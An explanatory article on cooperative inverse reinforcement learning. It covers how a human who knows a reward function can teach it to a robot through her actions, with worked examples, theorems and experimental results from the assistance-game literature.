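# Teacher signalling in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: can a human convey its utility function through its actions?

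## The game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that does not

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together towards a goal only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people want when they are bad at writing it down. The model is a game between two players, "the human" and "the robot" (which may be any software agent). Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot can help more when it knows the goal, so the human does better by acting in ways that inform it. Researchers disagree about whether such signalling can convey a whole utility function, what conditions it requires, and whether fallible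 people can do it well enough.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that CIRL is, strictly speaking, the simplest member of a family called assistance games. Many authors use the two names interchangeably.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and higher numbers are better. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the sum of the rewards it brings on average, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. A utility function scores whole courses of events. In this model that score is the discounted sum of rewards, so a robot that has learned the reward function has also learned the utility function.

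Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of planning, which derives behaviour from a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. The main difficulty was that too many would. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an expert keeps returning to one state, which leads at random to any of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain this behaviour.

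Their answer was to stop looking for a single reward function and to keep a probability distribution over all the candidates. This is what the literature means by the robot's belief. They also dropped the assumption that the expert never errs, and modelled the chance of each action as

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ stands for a candidate reward function, and Q is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random and her behaviour carries no information; as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action. A person who fits this formula is called "noisily rational", or Boltzmann-rational. She makes mistakes, but the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. One justification for the formula, given by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) in *Reward-rational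 (implicit) choice*, is that it assumes the least about a person beyond her choices being good enough on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in the plan to solve the alignment problem with IRL, in which a robot watches people, infers their reward function and maximises it. The first is that the robot adopts the reward function as its own, so a robot that watches people who want coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by making the human's reward the robot's objective, so that the robot makes the coffee while the person washes her face.

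The other, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as she would if nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show where the backup supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. Standard IRL doesn't model a good teacher, who would stop to show these things, or a good pupil, who would ask about the button with the steam symbol. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) traces the fault to two hidden assumptions, that the robot only watches and that the human ignores its need to learn.

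### The definition and what it grants

A CIRL game consists of the following parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see;
- A<sub>H</sub> and A<sub>R</sub>, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, fixes what this human wants;
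- R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- P<sub>0</sub>, the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ;
- γ, the discount factor.

The parameter θ could be a set of tests rather than a number. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *AssistanceZero* for an assistant that writes software, where θ would be the tests that the program should pass.

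The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players choose an action, receive the same reward, and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's policy may depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so the robot cannot infer θ from the rewards it receives. In some later versions, the players take turns. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first in each step and the robot responds.

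This model makes strong assumptions. The human knows θ from the start (a disputed assumption, which Hadfield-Menell has relaxed in later work), and θ never changes. Both players know the prior, and each sees the other's actions without error. The human can therefore work out what the robot believes at any moment, provided she also knows how it interprets her actions. Real people cannot do that exactly. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) assume that people estimate the robot's belief from its behaviour and sometimes get it wrong. The true θ must also be in Θ. Filan remarked in the interview that a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from a list of hypotheses that leaves out the true one.

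### One round in a kitchen

Malik and colleagues illustrate the game with a meal. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. In their version, the players prepare ingredients side by side over several steps. A smaller version, with payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, takes one round. The human puts bread, meat or tomatoes on the table. The robot sees the ingredient and cooks one of the dishes. Both players receive 1 point if the ingredient belongs in the dish she wants, and 4 more if the robot cooks that dish.

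The robot starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each dish. Suppose it assumes the human is noisily rational with β = 2 and thinks only of her own point. If she wants soup, all three ingredients are equally good, and she picks each with probability one third. If she wants a sandwich, bread and meat are each worth 1 and tomatoes are worth 0. The formula then gives bread and meat a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 each and tomatoes a weight of 1, so she picks bread, meat and tomatoes with probabilities 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

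Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its prior belief in each dish by the probability of the observed action under that dish, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. For tomatoes, the products are 0.5 × 0.33 for soup and 0.5 × 0.06 for the other dish, which gives a belief of 0.84 in soup.

| Ingredient on the table | Probability if she wants soup | Probability if she wants a sandwich | Robot's new belief in soup |
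|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Bread | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Meat | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The robot now cooks the meal with the higher expected reward under its new belief. After tomatoes, the expected reward is 0.84 × 4 = 3.4 points for soup and 0.6 for a sandwich, so the robot cooks soup. After bread or meat, it cooks a sandwich.

The robot's decision depends on its prior as well as the evidence. If it had started with a belief of 0.7 in soup, the bread would have lowered that belief only to 0.62, so a human who wanted a sandwich would have got soup.

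### Why teaching pays

Suppose the human wants soup and the robot again gives even odds to soup and a sandwich. Her own action earns her 1 point whether she chooses bread or tomatoes. But tomatoes lead the robot to cook soup, for a total of 5 points, while bread leads it to make a sandwich and leaves her with 1, so she should choose tomatoes. The reward function has no term for the robot's belief, and the extra points come entirely from the dish the robot makes.

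The shared reward gives the human a motive to teach and the robot a motive to learn, though neither objective appears in the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a key property of the model. Efficient learning is the goal in the older field of optimal teaching, but in CIRL it arises only to the extent that a better-informed robot earns more reward. Once the robot knows enough, the human has no motive to teach it more. The motive to teach also depends on making the human a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model by Fern and co-workers, who treated the human as part of the robot's environment. The human in that model follows a fixed pattern of behaviour and has no reason to change it, whatever the robot might learn.

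Game theorists would call the choice of tomatoes a best response, meaning the policy that earns the most when the other player's policy stays fixed. The robot in the kitchen plays a best response to a human who thinks only of her own point, and the human who sets out tomatoes for soup plays a best response to that robot. In this example, teaching the robot doesn't reduce what she earns, because soup needs all three ingredients anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in other games the best response is an action that earns the human less in the short run than the one she would have taken alone.

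To be optimal, a pair of policies must do more than this. It must earn the most on average over everything the human might want, and finding such a pair requires choosing both policies together. With three ingredients and two dishes, the human has nine possible rules for which ingredient to set out for each dish. Four of them earn the full 5 points whichever dish she wants, as long as the robot interprets her choice by the same rule. One of the four is tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich. Another is bread for soup and meat for a sandwich. If the human follows the first rule and the robot follows the second, she sets out bread when she wants a sandwich, and the robot makes soup.

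This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do if they "coordinate perfectly before **H** observes θ", where H is the human. Because they plan before she sees θ, the plan must cover what she will do under every possible θ. Once she has seen θ, anything she tells the robot is itself a signal and would have to be one of her actions in the game. To compute the optimal pair, they imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them a rule to follow. They show that this coordinator needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, which makes the computation much easier than it is for cooperative games in general. They also concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

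Recent theory supports the value of prior agreement. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same short game many times with no agreed language, and whose goal may change from round to round. Unlike the robot in the original game, this assistant sees the reward after each round. The paper gives learning rules for both players that, over many rounds, bring the pair to at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Although the players have no conflict of interest, they are limited by the number of possible conventions and by the need for each action to both earn reward and carry a message.

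### Information that leaks and information that someone sends

People reveal a great deal about their preferences without trying to. Jeon and colleagues say that such information leaks, and distinguish it from information that people communicate on purpose. They give the example of shoes lined up at a front door, from which a robot can infer that somebody cares about keeping them tidy. Similarly, a person who hits the off switch in a panic is trying to prevent a disaster, not to teach the robot. But because she could have left the robot running, it can infer that she preferred stopping it to letting it carry out its plan.

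In the kitchen, a human who attends only to the task (a literal human) sets out tomatoes one time in three when she wants soup, because soup needs them. One who is thinking about the robot (a pedagogic human) sets them out every time. The tomatoes look the same to the robot in both cases, but how it should interpret bread depends on which kind of human it is watching. Bread is weak evidence for a sandwich if the human is literal, but close to proof if she is pedagogic, since she would have set out tomatoes if she wanted soup. A literal robot interprets actions as if the human were literal, and a pragmatic robot as if she were pedagogic, so a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human can become very confident of the wrong dish.

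Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that a human who understands how the robot learns will depart from her own best action whenever teaching the robot is worth more than the reward she gives up. Fisac and colleagues hold that people already teach and interpret one another this way, so a robot built on models of human cognition can reach a shared interpretation of actions with them. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that when actions carry no penalty, the human can use them as a code, with left for zero and right for one, to convey a utility function of any complexity to a robot that decodes by the same rule. Others prefer a robot that interprets actions literally, because pragmatic interpretation relies more on guessing whether the human means to teach. Lazarski and Fisac report this worry and dispute it. Still others doubt that people can teach well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation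 Learning* (2018) argues that a person may find it easier to perform a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because teaching would require her to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

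## The view that a human will teach by departing from its own best action

The human in the kitchen lost no reward by teaching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that teaching is sometimes worth a short-term loss. If they are right, a designer who builds a robot to learn from expert demonstrations should expect its users to depart from the efficient behaviour that IRL assumes.

### Learning first, then acting alone

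The argument concerns apprenticeship learning, in which a person demonstrates a sample task and a robot then carries out a similar one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a CIRL game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and tries to use what it has learned to earn as much reward as it can.

Once deployment begins, the robot sees no more human actions, so its belief about θ stays fixed. Theorem 2 of the paper, which extends a result by Ramachandran and Amir, gives the best policy for this phase: the robot should act as though θ were equal to the mean of its belief. This is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum with weights θ. The robot judges a plan by its average reward over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely the robot thinks each value is. This average equals the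 plan's reward under the mean θ, so the robot can plan for that value alone.

This makes the teacher's job easier. She only has to move the mean of the robot's belief to a value at which the robot will choose the right plan, even if it remains uncertain.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's example is a person who wants office supplies. Her reward for p paperclips and q staples is

R = θp + (1 − θ)q

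where θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 she cares only about staples, at θ = 1 only about paperclips, and at θ = 0.5 she values them equally. The robot starts with a uniform prior, so every value of θ is equally likely. In the learning phase the human makes two items, which can be two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. In deployment the robot makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The mixed plan yields more items in total (100 rather than 90), but it is the best plan only for someone whose preferences are fairly balanced. If the mean of the robot's belief is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes the mixture when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

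Suppose first that the human gives an expert demonstration. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options are worth 1 to her, and in the paper she makes one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour infers from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean of that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

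Now suppose the human takes the robot's reactions into account. If she makes two staples, she ends up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes two paperclips, she ends up with 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. If she makes one of each, she ends up with 51 of each, worth 51 in total whatever θ is.

| θ | Total after two staples | Total after one of each | Total after two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
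| 0.30 | 64.4 | 51 | 27.6 |
| 0.45 | 50.6 | 51 | 41.4 |
| 0.49 | 46.9 | 51 | 45.1 |
| 0.60 | 36.8 | 51 | 55.2 |

Making two staples is as good as making one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she switches from one of each to two paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values her best response is to make one of each, although an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

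At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 in the learning phase by making one of each. This leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, rather than 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1 in deployment.

She doesn't always teach, however. At θ = 0.445, having the robot make the mixture is better for her by only 0.05, and asking for it would lose her 0.11. So she makes two staples and accepts the slightly worse result from the robot.

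### What the example proves

The example is the proof of Theorem 3. In the paper's notation, π<sup>E</sup> is the expert's policy and **br** means "best response to", and the theorem is that there are apprenticeship games in which

**br**(**br**(π<sup>E</sup>)) ≠ π<sup>E</sup>

The inner **br** is the robot's best response to a human it expects to act as an expert, which is to learn by inverse reinforcement learning. The outer **br** is the human's best response to that robot, and it differs from what the expert would do. A robot that assumes expert behaviour therefore gives the human a reason to act differently.

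The robot need not change its behaviour if it finds out that she is teaching. If she makes one of each, it would now infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean of that range is still 0.5, so it would still make 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing policy while the other's stays the same, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a pair a pedagogic equilibrium.

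Theorem 3 is only an existence result, and the gain in the example is modest. Averaged over the uniform prior, the expert's demonstrations lead to a total reward of 69, and teaching adds about 0.27 to that. The human departs from her own best action for only about 11% of the possible values of θ. The gain also depends on how much the robot can do. If it could make only a fiftieth as much, the range in which she departs would shrink by half, to values between 0.474 and 0.526. Such teaching helps most when a short lesson precedes a long deployment. However, she loses little by teaching, because she departs only where she is nearly indifferent between her options, and she never gives up more than 0.11 of an item.

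The human also doesn't convey the exact value of θ, because her three possible actions can tell the robot only which of three ranges it is in. That is all the robot needs to choose among its three plans, but it might not be enough for the next job. Suppose θ is 0.45 and the robot, having seen her make one paperclip and one staple, must later choose between making 100 paperclips and 95 staples. Its mean estimate of θ is 0.5, so it makes the paperclips, which are worth 45 to her, when the staples would have been worth 52. Knowing her teaching rule would not help, because the mean would still be 0.5.

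### How to compute an instructive demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could search through all the policies when each side had three actions. For larger problems, they use a shortcut that applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as how close it is to a certain place, and θ gives the weight of each feature. Adding up each feature along a route gives the route's feature counts, which determine its reward for a given θ. Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore have the same expected reward under any θ.

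The robot in this method copies the feature counts it has seen in the demonstration. The human can exploit that by asking which feature counts the robot ought to produce in deployment, given the true θ, and then choosing a route that resembles them. Her rule is to pick the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ<sub>θ</sub> − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she earns along the route, whose feature counts are φ(τ). The second penalizes the squared distance between those counts and the target counts φ<sub>θ</sub>. η sets how much she cares about teaching. At η = 0 she gives an expert demonstration, and as η grows she accepts less reward to get closer to the target counts.

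Suppose a map has two good places, one worth 1 point per step and the other 0.9. An expert who starts near the better place might spend six steps there and none at the other, for 6 points. But the robot may later start anywhere, and from many starting points it should go to the other place because it is nearer. If the robot's ideal routes average three steps at each place, the expert's route is at a squared distance of 3² + 3² = 18 from that average. A tour that spends two steps at each place and the rest of its time walking between them earns 3.8 points, but its squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2. The human prefers the tour once η exceeds about 0.14.

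The human uses the squared distance as a proxy for the robot's regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ rather than the true value. The human really wants to reduce regret, but computing it for every candidate route would take too long. The method also assumes that the robot learns by matching feature counts. Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse, in *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original paper doesn't spell out this assumption and that some IRL algorithms don't meet it. If the robot used one of those, the human would be choosing routes to suit a different learning method.

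### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, starting from the middle, and the robot steers itself for the second half. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the robot starts its half from a random square. Each feature is highest at one fixed point and fades with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows the features' weights, which can be anything from −1 to 1, so a point may be worth visiting or avoiding.

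The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for weights that make the expected feature counts match the observed ones and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the route. The experiment compared a human who gave expert demonstrations with one who followed the rule for instructive demonstrations. Both faced the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, in versions of the task with three features and with ten.

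In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the point with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that point is. The instructive route visits both areas of high reward, which lets the robot infer a reward function much closer to the true one.

There were three measures of success, and lower is better on all of them. The main one was the robot's regret. The second was the KL divergence between the probability distributions over routes under the inferred and true reward functions, which is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The third was the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

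| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. With three features, they removed nearly all of the regret. This is much stronger support for teaching than the office supplies example provides, and it suggests that the gain there was small because of the example chosen.

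With ten features, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the distance between the robot's estimate and the true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot had learned to behave well on this map without learning much more about what the human valued. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the low regret as encouraging, and it is for a robot that will stay on the same map. But good performance after a lesson is poor evidence that the lesson has conveyed a utility function, and the remaining errors could matter on a different map.

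The 2016 paper describes the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten features. Hadfield-Menell's thesis covers the same experiment but reports a larger advantage with three, and concludes that fewer features make teaching easier. The results mostly support the thesis. Teaching reduces regret by about the same amount in both versions of the experiment (11.1 and 11.8), but it improves the other two measures far more with three features.

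None of the three measures counts the reward the human gave up while demonstrating, so the table shows how well the robot learned but not whether the exchange was worthwhile overall. Drieux and colleagues got a less clear result when they rebuilt the experiment on a 10 × 10 grid. Over 50 runs, the instructive demonstrations generally led to better inferences, but the results varied widely, especially in regret. They had no access to the original code and had to make many choices themselves, so the difference may come from those choices. Their study is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the original effect.

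### How much error the robot should expect

In a further test, Hadfield-Menell varied the robot's assumed β (how reliably it expected the human to pick good actions) while the human gave instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest at an intermediate β, meaning the robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly good but not perfect.

A robot that expects the human to act randomly learns nothing from her actions. Many reward functions have the same best route, and a robot that expects her to act perfectly considers that route equally likely under all of them, so she cannot show it which one is hers.

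The same pattern appears in the office supplies example. Suppose the robot sees two staples and must infer whether θ is 0.1, a strong preference for staples, or 0.49, almost no preference. If it assumes that the human is noisily rational about her own two items, the probabilities are as follows.

| Assumed β | Chance of two staples if θ = 0.1 | Chance of two staples if θ = 0.49 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
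| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1, the human would choose almost at random whether her preference was strong or weak. At β = 1,000, she would certainly make two staples in either case, because even a tiny preference would determine her choice. The robot learns something about the strength of her preference only at β = 5, because someone who hardly cares would often have chosen differently.

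The human's actual reliability also matters, and she may be able to change it. Hadfield-Menell considers a separate game in which the human repeatedly labels the action she prefers and the robot decides what to do. The robot learns slowly from careless labels, though in the long run it can improve on her choices a great deal. Careful labels teach it faster but leave less for it to improve. Care usually takes attention and effort, so a human who labels more carefully for the robot's sake also gives something up to teach it, even if she never picks an action she thinks is worse.

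### The teacher in the model

All the teachers in these experiments were programs. Each knew the true weights exactly, and the instructive ones also had a rule designed around the robot's learning algorithm. The results therefore establish what good teaching would be worth, and they leave open whether a person could do it. (Experiments with real people have since addressed this question.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict from this argument that experienced users of apprenticeship systems will give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly rather than ones that earn the most reward. They also warn designers that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs, and cite an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. The warning is sound even if people teach badly, because a robot that assumes every demonstration is an expert's will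 misinterpret any attempt to teach, skilled or clumsy. The prediction, however, holds only if users notice how the robot learns and care enough about its later performance to change what they do. Researchers disagree about whether the robot should then expect to be taught.

Two players may fail to communicate even when each responds as well as possible to the other. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example in which a human is equally likely to like or dislike lava. She first acts in a world where her feelings about lava make no difference and two routes are equally good. Later, the robot must choose between a copy of this world with lava and a copy without. If she picks her route at random, the robot learns nothing from it and has to guess. If the robot ignores her route, she has no reason to choose it carefully. Neither can do better by changing alone, so they are in equilibrium, but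 both would earn more if one route meant "I like lava" and the other meant "I don't".

The human and the robot would have to change together to reach the better outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubt that a real person could be made to follow a joint plan, but they suggest that computing one could help train people to be better teachers. They leave to future research the question of how two independent players would arrive at such a plan, a problem they call equilibrium acquisition.

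## The view that human and robot can reach a shared reading of actions

To explain how two independent players could arrive at a good joint plan, Fisac and colleagues draw on how people teach one another. They apply to CIRL a model from cognitive science in which a learner who knows that a teacher chose an example on purpose can conclude more from it than it would support on its own. They expect people to treat a robot as having beliefs and intentions. If people do, and the robot reasons as a human learner would, the person and the robot need not agree on anything beforehand.

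### How each side reasons about the other

Suppose the human has one of two goals, A or B, and the robot considers them equally likely. A human who wants A can only take action 1. A human who wants B can take action 1 or action 2, which serve B equally well.

A literal human always takes action 1 for A, and for B she picks one of the two actions at random.

A literal robot expects this behaviour. Action 1 is twice as likely under A as under B, so seeing it raises the robot's belief in A from 1/2 to 2/3. If the robot sees action 2, it becomes certain of B.

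A pedagogic human anticipates these conclusions. Suppose she chooses each action with probability proportional to the robot's resulting belief in her true goal. If she wants B, the robot's belief in B would be 1/3 after action 1 and 1 after action 2, so she takes action 2 three times as often as action 1. If she wants A, she can still only take action 1.

A pragmatic robot expects the human to choose her actions to teach it. It expects her to take action 1 every time if she wants A but only a quarter of the time if she wants B, so seeing action 1 now raises the probability it assigns to her wanting A to 4/5.

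The human can anticipate this stronger conclusion in turn, and so on.

| Round | Chance of action 1 if she wants B | Robot's belief in A after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

After n rounds the belief is 2n/(2n + 1), which approaches 1, so in the limit action 1 means A and action 2 means B. The human and the robot can each work through these rounds before either acts, without exchanging messages, as long as both start from the same assumptions about what a literal human would do.

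### When the reasoning ends in certainty

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) works out when this process leads to perfect communication. They describe the process as a way of turning one shared convention into a more effective one without prior agreement. They measure success by the average probability that the learner infers the idea the teacher had in mind.

The starting point is a table with a row for each action and a column for each goal, which records how likely a literal human is to take each action. For the example above it is:

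| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If all goals are equally likely at the start, the robot's step amounts to rescaling each row so that it adds up to 1, and the human's step does the same to each column. (Yang and colleagues work through the same case but begin with a robot's step, so their sequence is 1/2, 3/4, 5/6. It has the same limit.)

Their theorem covers tables with as many actions as goals, where each goal can be assigned a different action that it permits. Communication becomes perfect if and only if there is exactly one such assignment. In the example, A must have action 1, which leaves action 2 for B. Equivalently, the rows and columns can be reordered to make the table triangular, with only zeros below the main diagonal and none on it. One goal then permits a single action, the next permits its own action and perhaps the first goal's,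 and so on.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a learner has to identify a cut-off, which is 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below the cut-off are negative, and the rest are positive. Suppose the teacher can choose from only three lessons. Each shows that 0 is negative and that a different number, 1, 2 or 3, is positive. If 1 is positive, the cut-off must be 1. If 2 is positive, it could be 1 or 2, and if 3 is positive, it could be any of them. A literal learner assigns equal probability to every cut-off that fits the lesson, so even if the teacher always chooses the best lesson, the learner's average probability of being right is only (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.61.

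By the theorem, this rises to 1 if both sides keep reasoning about each other. Only the lesson with 3 fits a cut-off of 3, so it comes to mean 3. The lesson with 2 then has to mean 2, and the lesson with 1 means 1.

The theorem also explains why the human and the robot were stuck in Hadfield-Menell's lava example. Both routes are equally good whether she likes lava or not, so every entry in the table is 1/2. There are two ways to match routes to preferences, and rescaling favours neither. Fisac and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a red button and a blue one, which the human can press to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing the blue button to ask for a red object would work if the robot interpreted it that way. They expect people to settle on matching colours because that pairing stands out, but nothing in their model represents this, and they leave the problem open.

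Mistakes are also a problem. Suppose someone who wants A takes action 2 by accident one time in twenty. Both pairings are now possible, so the theorem rules out certainty. The robot's belief in A after action 1 starts at 0.66 and levels off at about 0.81, however long the two go on reasoning. A noisily rational human gives every action some probability, so a process that starts from her choices and follows these steps will never reach certainty. Yang and colleagues conclude that designers who want perfect communication need a model in which some combinations of action and goal are impossible.

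### Planning for both players at once

In a longer task, each action changes both the world and the robot's belief, and its value depends on everything that follows. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that their imaginary coordinator must solve a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a planning problem in which a single agent cannot see the whole state of the world and acts on a belief about it. In CIRL the hidden part is θ, so the number of states is the number of visible situations multiplied by the number of possible reward functions. In cooperative games generally, the hidden part would also include everything each player had seen, which makes the problem exponentially harder.

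The disadvantage is that the coordinator has a great many options. At each step it picks an action for the robot and a rule that tells the human what to do under every possible θ, which gives

|A<sub>H</sub>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> · |A<sub>R</sub>|

combinations. If each player has four actions, there are 64 combinations for two recipes and 16,384 for six.

Malik and colleagues found that the coordinator can ignore almost all of these rules. The human knows θ, and a planner that is considering some plan for the robot knows how the robot would respond to each of her actions. It can therefore calculate what she should do under each θ instead of trying every rule. The standard method for such problems, called a Bellman update, starts at the last step and works backwards. Malik and colleagues' version is

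V<sub>σ</sub>(s) = R(s) + γ · max<sub>a<sub>H</sub></sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>, s′) · V<sub>σ(a<sub>H</sub>)</sub>(s′)

Here s includes both the visible situation and θ. The robot's plan σ consists of an action a<sub>R</sub> to take now and a further plan σ(a<sub>H</sub>) for each action the human might take. The formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of future rewards, assuming the human chooses her best action. The planner now has to compare only the robot's actions, which with six recipes means four options instead of 16,384. Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal pair of policies.

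This change also removes the need to assume that the human never errs. The planner can average over her actions, weighting each by how likely she is to choose it, instead of taking the maximum. Fisac and colleagues had already found a solution for noisily rational humans, but Malik and colleagues' method works for any model in which her choices depend on how much each action is worth, given how the robot will respond.

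On a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a six-recipe task in about 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

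Combining the update with approximate methods made it possible to handle a task with around 10 billion states. POMDPs are still hard to solve in general, and the largest of these tasks is tiny compared with the situations of ordinary life. Laidlaw and colleagues have since solved more complex games set in Minecraft, a block-building video game.

### Cooking with simulated people

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. They earn a reward only if they complete the dish the human wants.

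In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes she probably wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot doesn't learn enough from this to change its belief. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. The two robots see the same actions and differ only in how they interpret them.

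A larger test used four recipes, all equally likely at the start. It compared a literal human and a literal robot with a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot.

| Human's reliability | Correct dish, literal pair | Correct dish, pedagogic and pragmatic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5 the second pair succeeded more than twice as often, and it did better than a literal pair whose human made no mistakes. At β = 1 neither pair did well, because the human's choices were too erratic to convey much.

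These results show the combined effect of the two changes, but not how much of the improvement comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. Malik and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. In a task with three ingredients and four recipes, they trained four robots to expect different kinds of human and paired each robot with four kinds of simulated human. The table gives the proportion of correct dishes.

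| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

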